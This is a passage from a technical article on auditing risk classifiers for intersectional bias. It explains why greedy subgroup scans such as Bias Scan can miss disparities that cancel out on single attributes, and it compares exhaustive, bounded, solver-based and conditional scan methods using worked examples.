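Neither attribute raises the risk by itself. But the model can represent the higher risk of the combination only by raising the risk for each attribute separately, so it multiplies the odds by 2.4 for each. It therefore overestimates the risk for people with one attribute and still underestimates it for people with both. It also underestimates the risk for people with neither attribute, which is why that group has the highest scan score even though its actual rate is not unusual.

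These errors are large. Two yes/no attributes give nine rectangular subgroups, so the simple threshold log(*N*/0.05) is 5.2, and all four groups score well above it. Yet the model's totals are exactly right when each attribute is taken alone. It predicts 391 + 609 = 1,000 cases among the self-employed, and 300 + 700 = 1,000 occur. It predicts 600 among everyone else, and 600 occur. The predicted and actual totals also match for new customers and for existing customers.

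*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives a starker example, an imaginary classifier that gives a positive label only to black men and white women. Half of each sex and half of each race receive the label, but no black woman does. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) uses a table of the same form to explain the American case of DeGraffenreid v General Motors, in which five black women sued the company over its seniority system. The court would not let them sue on behalf of black women, as opposed to black people or women.

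Both tables are stylised, but real data contain milder versions. In *Detecting Bias in Black-Box Models Using Transparent Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues fitted models with pairwise interactions to the COMPAS data. One of the stronger interactions was between sex and the number of prior convictions. It hardly changed the risk for men, but it lowered the risk for women with few convictions and raised it for women with more than about 10 to 20. They suspect that the general effect of prior convictions mostly fits men, who dominate the data, so the model needs the interaction to correct that effect for women. A regression without the interaction would overestimate the risk for women with few convictions and underestimate it for women with many. If the regression had a term for sex and one for each band of convictions, its average predictions for women and for each band would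 still be right.

### Why the regression is always right about single attributes

The cancellation follows from the equations that define the best fit. For person *i*, a logistic regression sets

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_{ij}$$

where $x_{ij}$ is 1 if the person has attribute value *j* and 0 otherwise. The fitting procedure chooses the coefficients that maximise the log-likelihood of the outcomes,

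$$\sum_i \left[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right]$$

If a person's log-odds rise slightly, that person's term changes at the rate $y_i - p_i$. Raising $\beta_j$ raises the log-odds of everyone with value *j* and of nobody else. At the maximum no coefficient can bring any further gain, so for every value *j*

$$\sum_{i\,:\,x_{ij}=1} (y_i - p_i) = 0$$

The number of outcomes among people with that value equals the sum of their predictions. The baseline $\beta_0$ applies to everyone, so the same equality holds for the whole data set. Software usually omits the term for one value of each attribute, but predictions for people with that value are calibrated too, because their totals equal the totals for the whole data set minus those for the other values.

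The best *q* for a subgroup makes the adjusted predictions add up to the observed outcomes. For every value of every attribute in the regression, the unadjusted predictions already do so, so the best *q* is 1 and the score is zero. The same is true when values of an attribute are merged, because the totals match for each value. Every subgroup defined by a single attribute therefore scores zero, however badly the model fits the intersections, and a search that starts by looking at one attribute finds no disparity at that step.

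If a regression on three yes/no attributes includes a term for every pair of values, every two-way group is calibrated as well. Any remaining error must then form a three-way pattern, in which each of the eight cells has a surplus or shortfall of the same number of cases, and changing any one attribute turns one into the other. Adding lower-order interactions therefore leaves only the disparities that are hardest for a greedy search to find.

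The result is guaranteed only on the data used for fitting, and only if the model has a term for each value. A model that treats age as one number can therefore be wrong about an age band. A penalty on large coefficients also breaks the equality between predicted and observed totals, but only slightly if the penalty is weak. With the most common form of penalty at unit strength, the totals in the lender's data would differ by less than one case per 2,000 people. Decision trees, neural networks and commercial scores do not have this guarantee.

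Attributes that the model leaves out can also show a marginal bias, which helped Zhang and Neill in their COMPAS analysis. Their refitted regression included only the COMPAS score and prior offences, so single-attribute steps could still lead towards young men or towards women with misdemeanor charges. If the regression had included all six attributes, a scan of the same data would have had the lender's problem.

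### A tree, a beam and a climb

An auditor can use a decision tree to look for groups where a classifier goes wrong. The auditor computes each person's residual, the outcome minus the prediction, and the tree splits the data on the attribute that best separates high residuals from low ones. It then splits each part in the same way. In the lender's data, the average residual is zero among the self-employed and among everyone else, and also among new customers and among existing ones. Neither split reduces the squared error, so a tree that requires every split to reduce it stops with all 4,000 people in a single group.

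Two splits together would reduce the squared error by about 3.8%, but all of that reduction comes from the second. A tree can still find the pattern if the program grows it fully before pruning the branches that do not reduce the error enough. With only these two attributes, the first split has to use one of them, and the next split reveals the errors. This works less well when there are twenty other attributes, because some of them will show chance differences in the residuals. The early splits will use those attributes, and each split leaves fewer people in which to find the real pattern.

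Zhang and Neill criticize trees for a different reason: splitting from the top down may break up the subgroup the auditor wants to find. If a tree first splits defendants by prior offences, women with misdemeanor charges end up spread across several branches, and the evidence in each may be too weak to justify another split. Tan and colleagues describe a tree-like audit by Chouldechova and G'Sell that recursively divides the data to find groups where two classifiers differ in fairness. A method of this kind has the same weakness if it chooses each split by testing attributes one at a time.

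Beam search keeps several candidates at each step to guard against a poor early choice. It is common in subgroup discovery, the branch of data mining that looks for describable groups with unusual outcomes. *Optimizing SubDisc Subgroup Quality* (van der Steeg, 2026) explains how the program SubDisc does it. The search first scores every group defined by one condition and keeps the best *w*, by default 100. It then adds a second condition to each of these, keeps the best 100 again, and continues to a chosen depth. It never reconsiders a group it has dropped.

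The search fails on the lender's data if it extends only groups that already look biased, because all four single conditions score zero at the first level. It succeeds if it fills its 100 places regardless of score, because all four conditions fit and their extensions include all four cells. A beam filled this way, with room for all the single conditions, will therefore lead the search to examine every pair, however the conditions score individually.

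The beam soon becomes too narrow to hold every candidate as the search goes deeper. Twenty yes/no attributes give 40 single conditions, which all fit, but 760 pairs, of which only 100 fit. For a pure three-way disparity, only 12 of those pairs lead to the biased cells, and all 12 look perfectly calibrated. If the other pairs differ only by chance, there is roughly a four-in-five chance that at least one of the 12 stays in the beam. If a hundred other pairs have small but real biases, probably none of the 12 will. Beam search is therefore weakest on a classifier with many ordinary biases, because pairs with minor biases displace the ones that lead to the three-way disparity.

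Early choices also constrain the subgroups that a beam search does find. SubDisc fixes the cut-off in a condition such as "age over 40" before it adds later conditions. Van der Steeg used four methods to readjust the cut-offs in finished subgroups from three standard data sets, and all four improved the subgroups to some degree.

Starting Bias Scan's coordinate ascent from the whole population does not help. The observed and predicted totals are both 1,600, so the starting score is zero. Optimizing over self-employment splits the borrowers into two halves. Each half contributes zero to the score at *q* = 1 and a negative amount at every other *q*, so no set of values scores above zero. The same happens with new and existing customers. Each step finds the exact maximum for its attribute, but both maxima are zero, so the search stops and reports no bias in a model that is wrong by nine points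 for every borrower.

Methods that don't search step by step can also miss these disparities. A linear regression of the residuals on the two attributes gives slopes of zero, both here and in the example of the black men and white women. This matters because Kearns and colleagues use fast linear regressions as a practical substitute for an exact audit.

### What a random start changes

Suppose the scan is searching for underestimation and its random starting subgroup is the self-employed. The score is still zero. Releasing self-employment doesn't raise it, so the scan keeps the restriction. It then releases the other attribute, which splits the self-employed into existing customers, with 91 fewer cases than predicted, and new customers, with 91 more. The scan keeps the new customers, and the score rises from zero to 18.0. The starting restriction scored zero on its own, but it kept the errors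 from cancelling when the scan separated new customers from existing ones.

This climb nevertheless stops at the second-highest-scoring group, the borrowers with both attributes. The highest-scoring underestimated group, at 22.8, is the borrowers with neither, and the search can reach it from there only by changing two attributes at once. Changing either one alone leads to an overestimated group, which scores zero in this scan. Of the nine possible starting groups, only the whole population leads to a final score of zero. If the order of the attributes is random, searches from the other eight reach each of the two underestimated groups equally often on average. A search from one random start therefore finds some bias with a probability of 8/9, but finds the highest-scoring group with a probability of only 4/9. Repeating the search from new random starts soon finds both groups.

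The same reasoning applies to larger patterns. Suppose a disparity depends on *k* yes/no attributes, has the same magnitude in every cell and changes sign whenever one attribute changes. Averaging over any one of these attributes cancels the disparity, so a climb succeeds only if its starting subgroup restricts at least *k* − 1 of them. If one attribute is unrestricted, the search can separate overestimated from underestimated people by choosing one of its values. If all *k* are restricted, the search starts in a single cell, and if the bias there runs in the wrong direction, changing any one attribute reverses it. If two or more are unrestricted, every step leaves at least one unrestricted, so the disparity still averages to zero.

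A yes/no attribute has three non-empty sets of values, and two of them restrict it. When the scan draws these sets with equal probability, the chance that one start succeeds is

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k + k\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{k-1}$$

The first term covers starts that restrict every attribute and the second those that leave exactly one free. The next table adds the chance that ten starts all fail, and a rough count of the people needed to make the disparity detectable in the first place. For the latter, the predicted risk is 40%, the overestimated cells have a rate of 25%, and one such cell has to reach log(*N*/0.05):

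| Attributes in the pattern | One start succeeds | 10 starts all fail | People needed in all cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | almost never | 420 |
| 3 | 0.74 | almost never | 1,000 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.2% | 5,400 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 33% | 290,000 |

These probabilities are only an illustration, because they assume data without noise, a perfectly balanced pattern and uniformly drawn starts. Ravishankar and colleagues say only that the scan selects a random non-empty set of values for each attribute, so the draws may not be uniform. If a program left each attribute free half the time instead of a third of the time, the chance for one start would fall to 0.19 with five attributes and 0.01 with ten.

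The last two columns should be read together. Ten restarts will probably miss a ten-way pattern, but such a pattern divides the population into 1,024 cells, and 5,000 records are too few to establish it with any search. In small data sets, sample size usually limits the audit before the search does. The search is the main limitation mainly in large data sets with many attributes, where a few climbs could miss a high-order disparity even if it is statistically obvious.

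Suppose instead that the disparity is confined to one cell, so the predictions are right for everybody except people with one particular value on each of *k* yes/no attributes. In noise-free data, a climb from the whole population now succeeds, because every correct restriction concentrates the bias. A climb from a random start can fail. If the start excludes the affected people on two attributes, removing either restriction leaves them excluded by the other, so the scan compares only calibrated groups. A random set of values for an attribute includes the right one two times out of three, so the formula above again gives the chance of success.

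Each kind of start therefore compensates for a weakness of the other, which is a good reason to use both, as Boxer and colleagues do. Zhang and Neill's original pseudocode doesn't specify a starting subgroup or include restarts. A literal implementation that started from the whole population would fail on the lender's four groups every time.

### What makes the search harder

Irrelevant attributes harm the search when data are noisy. Without noise, restricting them would still leave the bias visible in a smaller group. With ten irrelevant yes/no attributes, a random starting subgroup typically contains about one person in a hundred. For the lender that would be 40 borrowers, about ten in each cell. A gap of nine percentage points in a group of ten is less than one case, so the search will mostly follow chance fluctuations.

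Attributes with many values weaken the signal in another way. If ten occupations replaced self-employment, with five behaving like each of the original values, a random start might include three occupations of one kind and two of the other. Most of the errors would still cancel, leaving a fifth of the true gap. Because the score grows with the square of the gap, each person in the starting group would add only about a twenty-fifth as much to the score as in a group with occupations of only one kind.

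Auditors have good reasons to use a complexity penalty, but it makes greedy search more likely to stop too early. When all the bias sits in one cell, each correct restriction to one of two equal halves halves the number of people and doubles the average gap, so the score roughly doubles. Suppose a group defined by five yes/no attributes scores 20. The whole population then scores about 0.6, and the best first step raises this to 1.25. With a penalty of one point for each attribute value used to define a group, that step lowers the penalised score to 0.25, so the search stops. The full group would score 15 after penalties, but the search can't reach it from the whole population by steps that each improve the score. A random start can reach it if it already fixes one attribute at the right value and includes the affected people on the others, because each correct step then adds more than one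 point before the penalty.

Using few restarts makes all of these problems worse. AIF360's advertising tutorial runs only one iteration, which would be especially risky on training data, where a logistic regression is calibrated on every attribute it contains. If that search started from the whole population, it would repeat the failure in the lender example.

Boxer and colleagues planted biases in subgroups defined by one to four COMPAS attributes, then compared the subgroup their variant of the scan returned with the true one. Accuracy generally fell as the number of attributes rose. This fits the argument that greedy search misses intersectional disparities, but groups defined by more attributes also contain fewer people, so the drop could be due to weaker evidence rather than a failure of the search. The planted biases also all ran in one direction, which made them partly visible when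 looking at one attribute at a time, unlike a purely intersectional pattern.

### What makes it easier

Exact cancellation is fragile. Suppose the lender audits the same regression on next year's borrowers, and every group behaves as before, but the mix has shifted. There are now 1,200 people with neither attribute and 800 who are only self-employed, with 1,000 in each of the other groups. Errors still cancel among new customers, whose own mix has not changed, but no longer in the other three single-attribute groups:

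| Group | Predicted cases | Observed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Existing customers | 564 | 600 |
| New customers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Not self-employed | 642 | 660 |
| Self-employed | 922 | 940 |

A search that starts from the whole population, which scores 0.8, first narrows to existing customers because they score about 1.7. It then optimizes over self-employment and ends at the 1,200 people with neither attribute, who score 27.4.

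Chance can also break the balance. Even if next year's borrowers have the original mix, the four single-attribute totals will differ from their predictions by a few cases. Any small surplus in one half can lead the scan to restrict an attribute, which exposes the real errors. By a rough calculation, a single climb from the whole population would find the lender's bias this way about four times in five without a complexity penalty. With a penalty of one point per value, it would do so only slightly more than one time in ten, because most chance surpluses raise the score by less than a point. To find patterns that involve more attributes, the scan would need several such surpluses in a row.

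Bias in the training data can also show up on single attributes. In the earlier experiment with white women, the regression spread the planted bias over all women and all white people. Its predictions were calibrated for those two groups in the training data, but outcome rates were different in the audit data, so the predictions were off for women as a whole and for white people as a whole.

For reasons like these, real disparities will usually leave some marginal signal, so greedy search will rarely have nothing to follow. But the signal can still be too weak to guide the search.

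### How far the charge of greediness holds

A tree that requires a gain from every split, or a beam search that extends only promising groups, cannot find an intersectional disparity if all the broader groups containing it look calibrated. Rerunning the same search on the same data gives the same result. Growing the tree before pruning it, or widening the beam, reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. A beam that keeps every one-condition group is guaranteed to reach all two-way disparities, but it loses that guarantee for larger intersections once it has to discard candidates.

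Bias Scan can miss intersectional disparities when it makes only one climb from the whole population, although its choice of values within an attribute is exact. With random restarts, the probability of missing one is negligible for balanced patterns of two or three yes/no attributes when the cells contain plenty of data, but substantial for patterns of many attributes when there are only ten starts.

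An auditor can also choose the starting points deliberately. If the data has no noise and no other bias, starting one climb from each attribute value guarantees that some climb will detect any two-way pattern. For ten attributes with five values each, that takes 50 climbs. Starting from every pair of values extends the guarantee to three-way patterns and takes 1,125 climbs, and starting from every triple would take 15,000. The number of climbs grows steeply with the number of attributes in the pattern, which is consistent with the proof by Kearns and colleagues that auditing over many subgroups is computationally hard in the worst case. A score of zero from a few unplanned starts is therefore good evidence that no single attribute shows bias, but weak evidence that their intersections don't.

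## Other ways to search, and what they cost

Other methods search all the attributes together, so they can find disparities that Bias Scan misses because it improves the subgroup one attribute at a time. Some also prove that no better subgroup exists. But most search a smaller range of subgroups than Bias Scan does, and most measure something other than predictive bias.

### Why no fast method always succeeds

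Kearns and colleagues proved that, for large classes of subgroups, there is unlikely to be a fast method that never misses a biased subgroup. They define an audit for a classifier that accepts or rejects people, where the auditor searches a class of subgroups, such as all groups that a combination of attributes can define. A subgroup's unfairness is its share of the population multiplied by the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. If a group contains 20% of the people and the classifier accepts 80% of them, compared with 50% of everyone, its unfairness is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. If any subgroup exceeds a chosen level of unfairness, an auditing algorithm must, with high probability, find one that exceeds that level or a slightly lower one. It must also run in polynomial time, which rules out methods whose running time multiplies with every added attribute.

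Kearns and colleagues showed that this task is equivalent to a known problem, weak agnostic learning. In that problem, an algorithm receives labelled examples and a class of simple rules, none of which has to fit perfectly. If one of the rules predicts the labels noticeably better than chance, the algorithm must find a rule that also does better than chance, though perhaps by less.

The two problems are equivalent because group membership can serve as a rule for predicting the classifier's decisions. In the example above, the rule predicts "accepted" for members and "rejected" for everyone else. It is right about the accepted members (16% of the population) and the rejected non-members (46%), so its accuracy is 62%, which is 50% plus twice the unfairness. The same relationship holds whenever the classifier accepts half of all people, so finding an unfair group also means finding a rule that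 is more accurate than a coin toss, and vice versa.

Learning theorists had already shown that weak agnostic learning is hard even for simple rules. These include conjunctions, which require several conditions at once ("woman and under 25 and no priors"), and linear thresholds, which weight each attribute and require the total to reach some value. So for some data sets, no polynomial-time algorithm can carry out the audit, assuming certain other problems have no fast solution either.

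The proof covers acceptance rates and false positive rates, but the same difficulty should apply to Bias Scan. Suppose a classifier predicts a 50% risk for everybody and all attributes are yes/no, so rectangular subgroups are the same as conjunctions. F(S) is then between two and four times the number of people in S multiplied by the square of the gap between their observed and predicted rates. If any group had substantial unfairness, the group with the highest F(S) would have some too. A fast method that always maximised F(S) would therefore solve the problem that Kearns and colleagues proved hard.

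The theorem covers only the worst case, and Kearns and colleagues point out that machine-learning practitioners routinely get good results on problems that are hard in the worst case. Their equivalence also holds for each data set separately, so a learning method that works well on a particular data set can also be used to audit it.

The theorem also allows conjunctions of any length, but auditors mostly want groups they can describe in a sentence. Twenty attributes with five values each form about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ conjunctions. Only 147,350 of these have three conditions or fewer, and about 52 million have five or fewer, so a computer can check every conjunction of up to five conditions.

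Kearns and colleagues also criticise Zhang and Neill for auditing "all possible" subgroups, which they say creates a severe multiple-testing problem and risks overfitting. They overstate the problem, because Bias Scan considers only rectangular subgroups and its bootstrap test accounts for how many it searches. But they are right that Zhang and Neill give no formal guarantee about how a detected bias will carry over to new data.

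### Checking every subgroup that is large enough

Adding a condition to a group can't make it larger. If fewer than 50 women under 25 face a felony charge, a search that requires at least 50 members can skip every narrower group among them. *Fast Exhaustive Subgroup Discovery with Numerical Target Concepts* (Lemmerich, Atzmueller and Puppe, 2015) describes several earlier data-mining methods that save work only in this way. Such a search scores every conjunction that meets the minimum size, so it cannot miss a disparity just because the broader groups look calibrated.

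A simple count shows how much work this saves. If a data set has *M* attributes, each person belongs to 2 to the power *M* conjunctions of single values, because each attribute either appears with that person's value or is left out. With *n* people and a minimum size of *m*, the number of conjunctions that are large enough is at most

$$\frac{n \times 2^M}{m}$$

In *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025) count 5.77 billion possible subgroups in census data on 13,837 people from Hawaii and Maine, with 14 attributes. By the formula, at most 23 million of these can contain ten or more people, and a computer scoring a million per second would finish in under half a minute. However, the limit doubles with each extra attribute, so with 30 attributes it would be about 1.5 trillion subgroups, which would take 17 days to score at the same rate.

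Scoring every conjunction of single values is easy on the COMPAS data, because the six attributes form only 8,316 of them, counting the whole population as one. This takes about as many computations as 50 climbs of Bias Scan.

A search with a fixed minimum group size misses small groups with severe errors, but a minimum based on the score is safer. For example, in a scan for overestimation, each person with a predicted risk of 40% can add at most 0.51 to F(S). If everyone has this predicted risk and the best score so far is 20, a group needs at least 40 people to beat it, so the search can skip smaller groups without missing the highest-scoring group.

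### Bounds that rule out whole branches

Lemmerich and colleagues use this idea more generally. For each group, they calculate an optimistic estimate, which is an upper limit on the score of every narrower group inside it. If that limit is no higher than the best score already found, the search skips those narrower groups and is still guaranteed to find the best score.

One of their examples has eight records with an average value of 50. One group contains the values 100, 75, 53 and 12, which exceed the average by 40 in total. A narrower group could have an excess of at most 50 + 25 + 3 = 78, by keeping only the three values above 50. If the search has already found a group with an excess of 78, it can skip every group inside this one.

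Lemmerich and colleagues did not study classifiers, but an auditor could use each person's residual as the value. One score they tested multiplies the gap in averages by the square root of the group's size. When everyone has the same predicted risk and the gaps are small, this score ranks groups in nearly the same order as F(S).

They tested two algorithms on 24 public data sets, using an office computer and conjunctions of single values. On a data set of adults' incomes, with up to five conditions, the bounds reduced the number of groups to evaluate from 8.5 million to 1,872. The table gives the faster algorithm's time for this score:

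| Data set | Up to 2 conditions | Up to 4 conditions | Up to 6 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| adults (incomes) | 2.5 seconds | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
| census-kdd (a larger census file) | 92 seconds | 8 minutes | 58 minutes |
| spambase (emails) | 6 seconds | 13 minutes | over 4 hours |

The email data took so long because many groups had similar scores, so the bounds ruled out few of them. This could also be a problem for a significance test, because the predictions are right in each simulated data set, so no group stands out and the search will often be slow. An auditor could avoid the simulations by starting the search with log(*N*/0.05) as the score a group must exceed, where *N* is the number of possible groups. The search would then either find a significant group or prove that none exceeds this threshold.

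### Handing the problem to a solver

Mixed-integer optimization is a technique for problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. The user describes the problem with linear formulas, and a solver looks for the best solution. Němeček and colleagues apply it to maximum subgroup discrepancy, which is the largest difference, across all conjunctions, between a group's shares of two populations. If young men make up 30% of the defendants who reoffended and 18% of those who did not, their discrepancy is 12 percentage points.

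The formulation gives each possible condition a variable that is 1 if the group's definition includes it and 0 if not. Other variables record who belongs to the group. Linear constraints exclude anyone who fails a chosen condition and include anyone who meets them all. The solver divides the possible groups into branches and calculates an upper limit on the score within each. It stops when no remaining branch can beat the best group found, which proves that this group is optimal.

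Němeček and colleagues tested the method on ten sets of US census data with between 1,229 and 5.77 billion subgroups, requiring at least ten people in a group. They used five sample sizes for each data set and repeated each test five times. With a ten-minute limit, the solver found the optimum in all but 13 of the 250 runs. Those 13 had both many attributes and many people.

An exact answer for the sample can still be wrong for the population. Their theorem limits this error, and the sample size it requires grows only in proportion to the number of yes/no attributes. But the required sample is large. With 14 such attributes, it takes about 104,000 people from each population to guarantee an error below five percentage points with 95% confidence.

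The toolkit *humancompatible.detect* runs this method in a few lines of Python. In its main example, it finds a disadvantaged age group within one race in an invented data set that looks fair by race and by age separately. Its running times may differ from the published ones because it uses HiGHS, an open-source solver, while the published experiments used Gurobi, a commercial one. Unlike the subset scan in AIF360, the toolkit proves that its result is optimal if the solver finishes. However, the scan covers far more subgroups. The 14 census attributes form about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ rectangular subgroups, roughly a billion for every conjunction of single values.

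In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) prove that when the two populations are the people a classifier accepts and those it rejects, the discrepancy equals Kearns and colleagues' measure of unfairness divided by the product of the acceptance and rejection rates. That product is the same for every group, so the same group is worst by both measures.

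They also tested the solver on different kinds of subgroups, using samples of 50,000 people from five of the census data sets. For conjunctions, it proved its results optimal within the limit of 10,000 seconds (almost three hours). It needed no more than ten minutes to find the same groups, but sometimes more than five.

For groups defined by linear thresholds, the solver could not prove optimality within 10,000 seconds, but the groups it found were more biased than those found by the regression method of Kearns and colleagues. These groups are harder to search because each person needs a separate yes/no variable, while conjunctions need only one for each possible condition. On the full data sets, with up to 378,817 people, the solver came within 2% of its final value after a few minutes. That value was not a proven optimum, so the solver may still have been far from the most biased group.

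A solver could probably maximise F(S) as well. For a fixed *q*, the score is a sum over people, which a solver can handle, and the complexity penalty is just as simple for conjunctions of single values. An auditor could solve for a range of *q* values and keep the best result. Rectangular subgroups would need a variable for each attribute value to record whether the group includes it. Neither paper tries this, so the running time is unknown. Němeček and colleagues cite an estimate that solvers become about 22% more efficient each year, apart from gains in hardware.

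### Generating suspicious combinations

All of these methods look for the single worst group or a short list. In *Intersectional Unfairness Discovery*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead try to find many different groups with high prediction loss, a measure of how poorly predictions match outcomes. They train a neural network to generate combinations of attributes like those in the data, and a second model to estimate the loss for any combination. They then adjust the generator to produce more combinations with a high estimated loss.

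They tested the method on 200,000 photographs of faces with 20 yes/no attributes, and on online comments that mention up to 25 identities, such as religions and sexual orientations. The method found many more high-loss combinations than a search based on a decision tree, including some held back from training. They did not compare it with a subset scan or an exact search, and it is not guaranteed to find the worst combination.

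High loss can also occur without bias. If a group has a 50% risk and the classifier predicts that, the average logarithmic loss is 0.69, because the outcomes are hard to predict. With this loss, the threshold of 0.3 that Xu and colleagues use in their main results would count as biased every group with a risk between about 9% and 91%, even if the classifier predicted that risk correctly. Data are also sparse. Twenty yes/no attributes form more than a million complete combinations, so 200,000 photographs leave at least four-fifths of them empty.

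Xu and colleagues see it as an advantage that the method can cover combinations for which there is no data. If a classifier does badly on young men aged 16 to 20 and 22 to 29, it probably does badly on those aged 21 too. To check some of these guesses, they used other AI models to generate texts and images of the missing kinds, and their classifiers had a high loss on these as well. This is weak evidence, since a classifier may do badly on artificial examples because they differ from real ones. The method is better suited to suggesting where to collect data than to establishing bias.

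### What each kind of subgroup can express

Every conjunction of single values is a rectangular subgroup that includes one value on some attributes and all values on the others. Every rectangular subgroup can be written as a linear threshold. Each person gets one point for every attribute on which they have an included value, and the group consists of those who score a point on all attributes. Linear thresholds can also describe groups that are not rectangular, such as people who meet at least two of three conditions.

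An exact search over a narrow class can therefore miss a bias that an approximate search over a wider class finds. Suppose 6,000 people are spread evenly over ten age bands and ten districts, with 60 in each combination. The classifier predicts a 40% risk for everyone. It is right except for three age bands in three of the districts, where only 25% have the outcome:

| Group | People | Observed rate | Score |
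|---|---|---|---|
| One affected age band in one affected district | 60 | 25% | 3.0 |
| One affected age band, all districts | 600 | 35.5% | 2.6 |
| All three affected bands in all three affected districts | 540 | 25% | 26.9 |

There are 121 conjunctions of single values, so the simple threshold for significance is 7.8. An exact search would prove that the best conjunction scores 3.0, which is below this threshold, so the auditor would find no significant bias. Bias Scan searches about a million rectangular subgroups, which raises the threshold to 16.9, but the full group of three age bands and three districts easily exceeds it. Greedy search finds this group in two steps from the whole population, choosing the age bands first and then the districts.

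When bias affects only one combination of values, it is harder to detect by searching the wider class of rectangular subgroups, because the threshold is higher. For the 14 census attributes, the threshold is 25.5 for conjunctions and 46.2 for rectangular subgroups. With a predicted risk of 40% and an observed rate of 25%, an affected group would need about 510 people to reach the lower threshold and 930 to reach the higher one. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes a related problem in which the uncertainty of each estimate eventually exceeds the disparity as subgroup definitions become finer.

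Wider classes can also be harder to interpret. In census data on travel times, the most biased conjunction that Němeček and colleagues found was white women. For comparison, they also found a linear group, defined by an inequality with 18 weights, and they concede that it is unclear who belongs to it. Rectangular subgroups fall between the two in how easy they are to interpret. Three neighbouring age bands are easy to understand, but the list of five COMPAS scores in Zhang and Neill's result is not.

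Bias Scan and searches over conjunctions both require continuous attributes, such as age, to be sorted into bands. Němeček and colleagues warn that the choice of bands can change which group looks worst. The auditing algorithm in *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) uses continuous attributes directly. It also separates systematic bias from variance, which prediction loss alone does not do.

### Why the scores cannot be compared

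Two methods may search the same subgroups and still pick different ones as the worst. Suppose a classifier predicts a 40% risk for two groups. One has 100 people and an observed rate of 10%, so the classifier predicts 30 cases too many. The other has 1,000 people and an observed rate of 36%, so it predicts 40 too many. The scan's score, F(S), is 22.6 for the smaller group and 3.4 for the larger one. A measure that multiplies size by gap, like the one Kearns and colleagues use, would rank the larger group first.

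Discrepancy and unfairness also ignore the classifier's predicted probabilities. If an auditor compares defendants who reoffended with those who did not, the group with the largest discrepancy may have a high rate of reoffending that the classifier predicted correctly. An auditor could look for predictive bias by comparing the people who had the outcome with the whole population weighted by predicted risk. If the predicted and actual total numbers of cases match, a group's discrepancy is its surplus or shortfall of cases divided by that total. The lender's four groups of borrowers would tie by this measure, because the model is off by 91 cases in each.

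Exact search and Bias Scan can be combined if they use the same score. When the table is small enough, an auditor can score every conjunction of single values and use the best one as an extra starting point for Bias Scan. Since a climb never lowers the score, the final subgroup will score at least as high as every conjunction. The greedy search therefore can't miss a bias confined to a single combination of values by stopping at a lower-scoring subgroup.

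| Method | Subgroups searched | What it maximises | Guarantee | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias Scan | Sets of values on each attribute | F(S) | Best choice for one attribute at a time | Can stop short of the best subgroup |
| Enumeration with a minimum size | Conjunctions of single values | Any score | Best group above the minimum size | Work can double with each attribute |
| Search with bounds (Lemmerich and colleagues) | Conjunctions up to a chosen length | Gap in averages, weighted by size | Best group up to that length | Slow when many groups score alike |
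| Solver, conjunctions (Němeček and colleagues) | Conjunctions of single values | Discrepancy | Proven optimum if it finishes | Large tables with many attributes |
| Solver, linear groups (Němeček and colleagues) | Linear thresholds | Discrepancy or unfairness | None within 10,000 seconds | Hard to solve and to interpret |
| Generator (Xu and colleagues) | Complete combinations of values | Estimated prediction loss | None | High loss need not mean bias |

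## Scans that compare groups: bias against a protected class and unequal error rates

Bias Scan compares each subgroup's outcomes with its predictions, so it can miss cases where a classifier treats one group worse than another. Suppose a classifier predicts a 40% risk of rearrest for all women, and police rearrest 40% of black women but 50% of other women. The predictions for black women are right, so a scan for overestimation gives them a score of zero. Yet a black woman is less likely to be rearrested than another woman with the same rating, so a judge who treats their ratings alike puts her at a disadvantage.

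Correct predictions can also lead to very unequal errors once someone turns them into decisions. In this invented example every prediction is right, and officials flag everyone with a predicted risk above 50%:

| Group | Predicted risk 60% | Predicted risk 20% | No new arrest | Flagged despite no new arrest | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 people | 50 people | 60 | 20 | 33% |
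| B | 20 people | 80 people | 72 | 8 | 11% |

The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the classifier flags. It is three times as high in group A because more of its members have a high risk. Bias Scan would find no predictive bias in this example.

Boxer and colleagues designed Conditional Bias Scan (CBS) to find both kinds of disparity. The auditor names a protected class, such as black defendants, and the scan looks for the subgroup of that class treated most differently from its counterpart outside the class. For example, it might compare black women with other women, or young black men with other young men. The method appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in a journal in 2026.

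### Separation and sufficiency

CBS can test two definitions of equal treatment. Separation requires that people with the same outcome receive the same predictions on average, whether or not they belong to the protected class. Sufficiency requires that people with the same prediction have the outcome equally often, whether or not they belong to the protected class. Groups A and B violate separation but satisfy sufficiency. The women in the first example violate sufficiency, because black women rated 40% have the outcome at a different rate from other people rated 40%.

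The scan covers both definitions by giving two variables different roles. The event variable is what it compares between the classes, and the conditional variable is what it holds fixed. Swapping them turns a test of separation into a test of sufficiency. An auditor can also choose between the predicted probabilities and the yes-or-no recommendations that officials derive from them, which gives four scans:

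| Scan | Event variable | Conditional variable |
|---|---|---|
| Separation, predictions | Predicted probability | Outcome |
| Separation, recommendations | Flagged or not | Outcome |
| Sufficiency, predictions | Outcome | Predicted probability |
| Sufficiency, recommendations | Outcome | Flagged or not |

The auditor can restrict a scan to one value of the conditional variable. A separation scan of recommendations compares false positive rates when it includes only people with no new arrest. A sufficiency scan restricted to flagged people compares how many of them go on to reoffend.

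### What would the protected class have received without bias?

Black defendants in the COMPAS data differ from other defendants in age and criminal record as well as race, so a raw comparison of the two classes would mix these differences together. CBS therefore estimates what each member of the protected class would have received if membership made no difference. It uses a method that economists developed for measuring the effects of a treatment:

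1. Fit a model that estimates each person's probability of belonging to the protected class from their other attributes. This probability is the propensity score.
2. Give each person outside the class a weight equal to the odds of their propensity score.
3. Fit a second model to these weighted people, predicting the event variable from the conditional variable and the other attributes.
4. Apply the second model to each member of the protected class to get an expected value.

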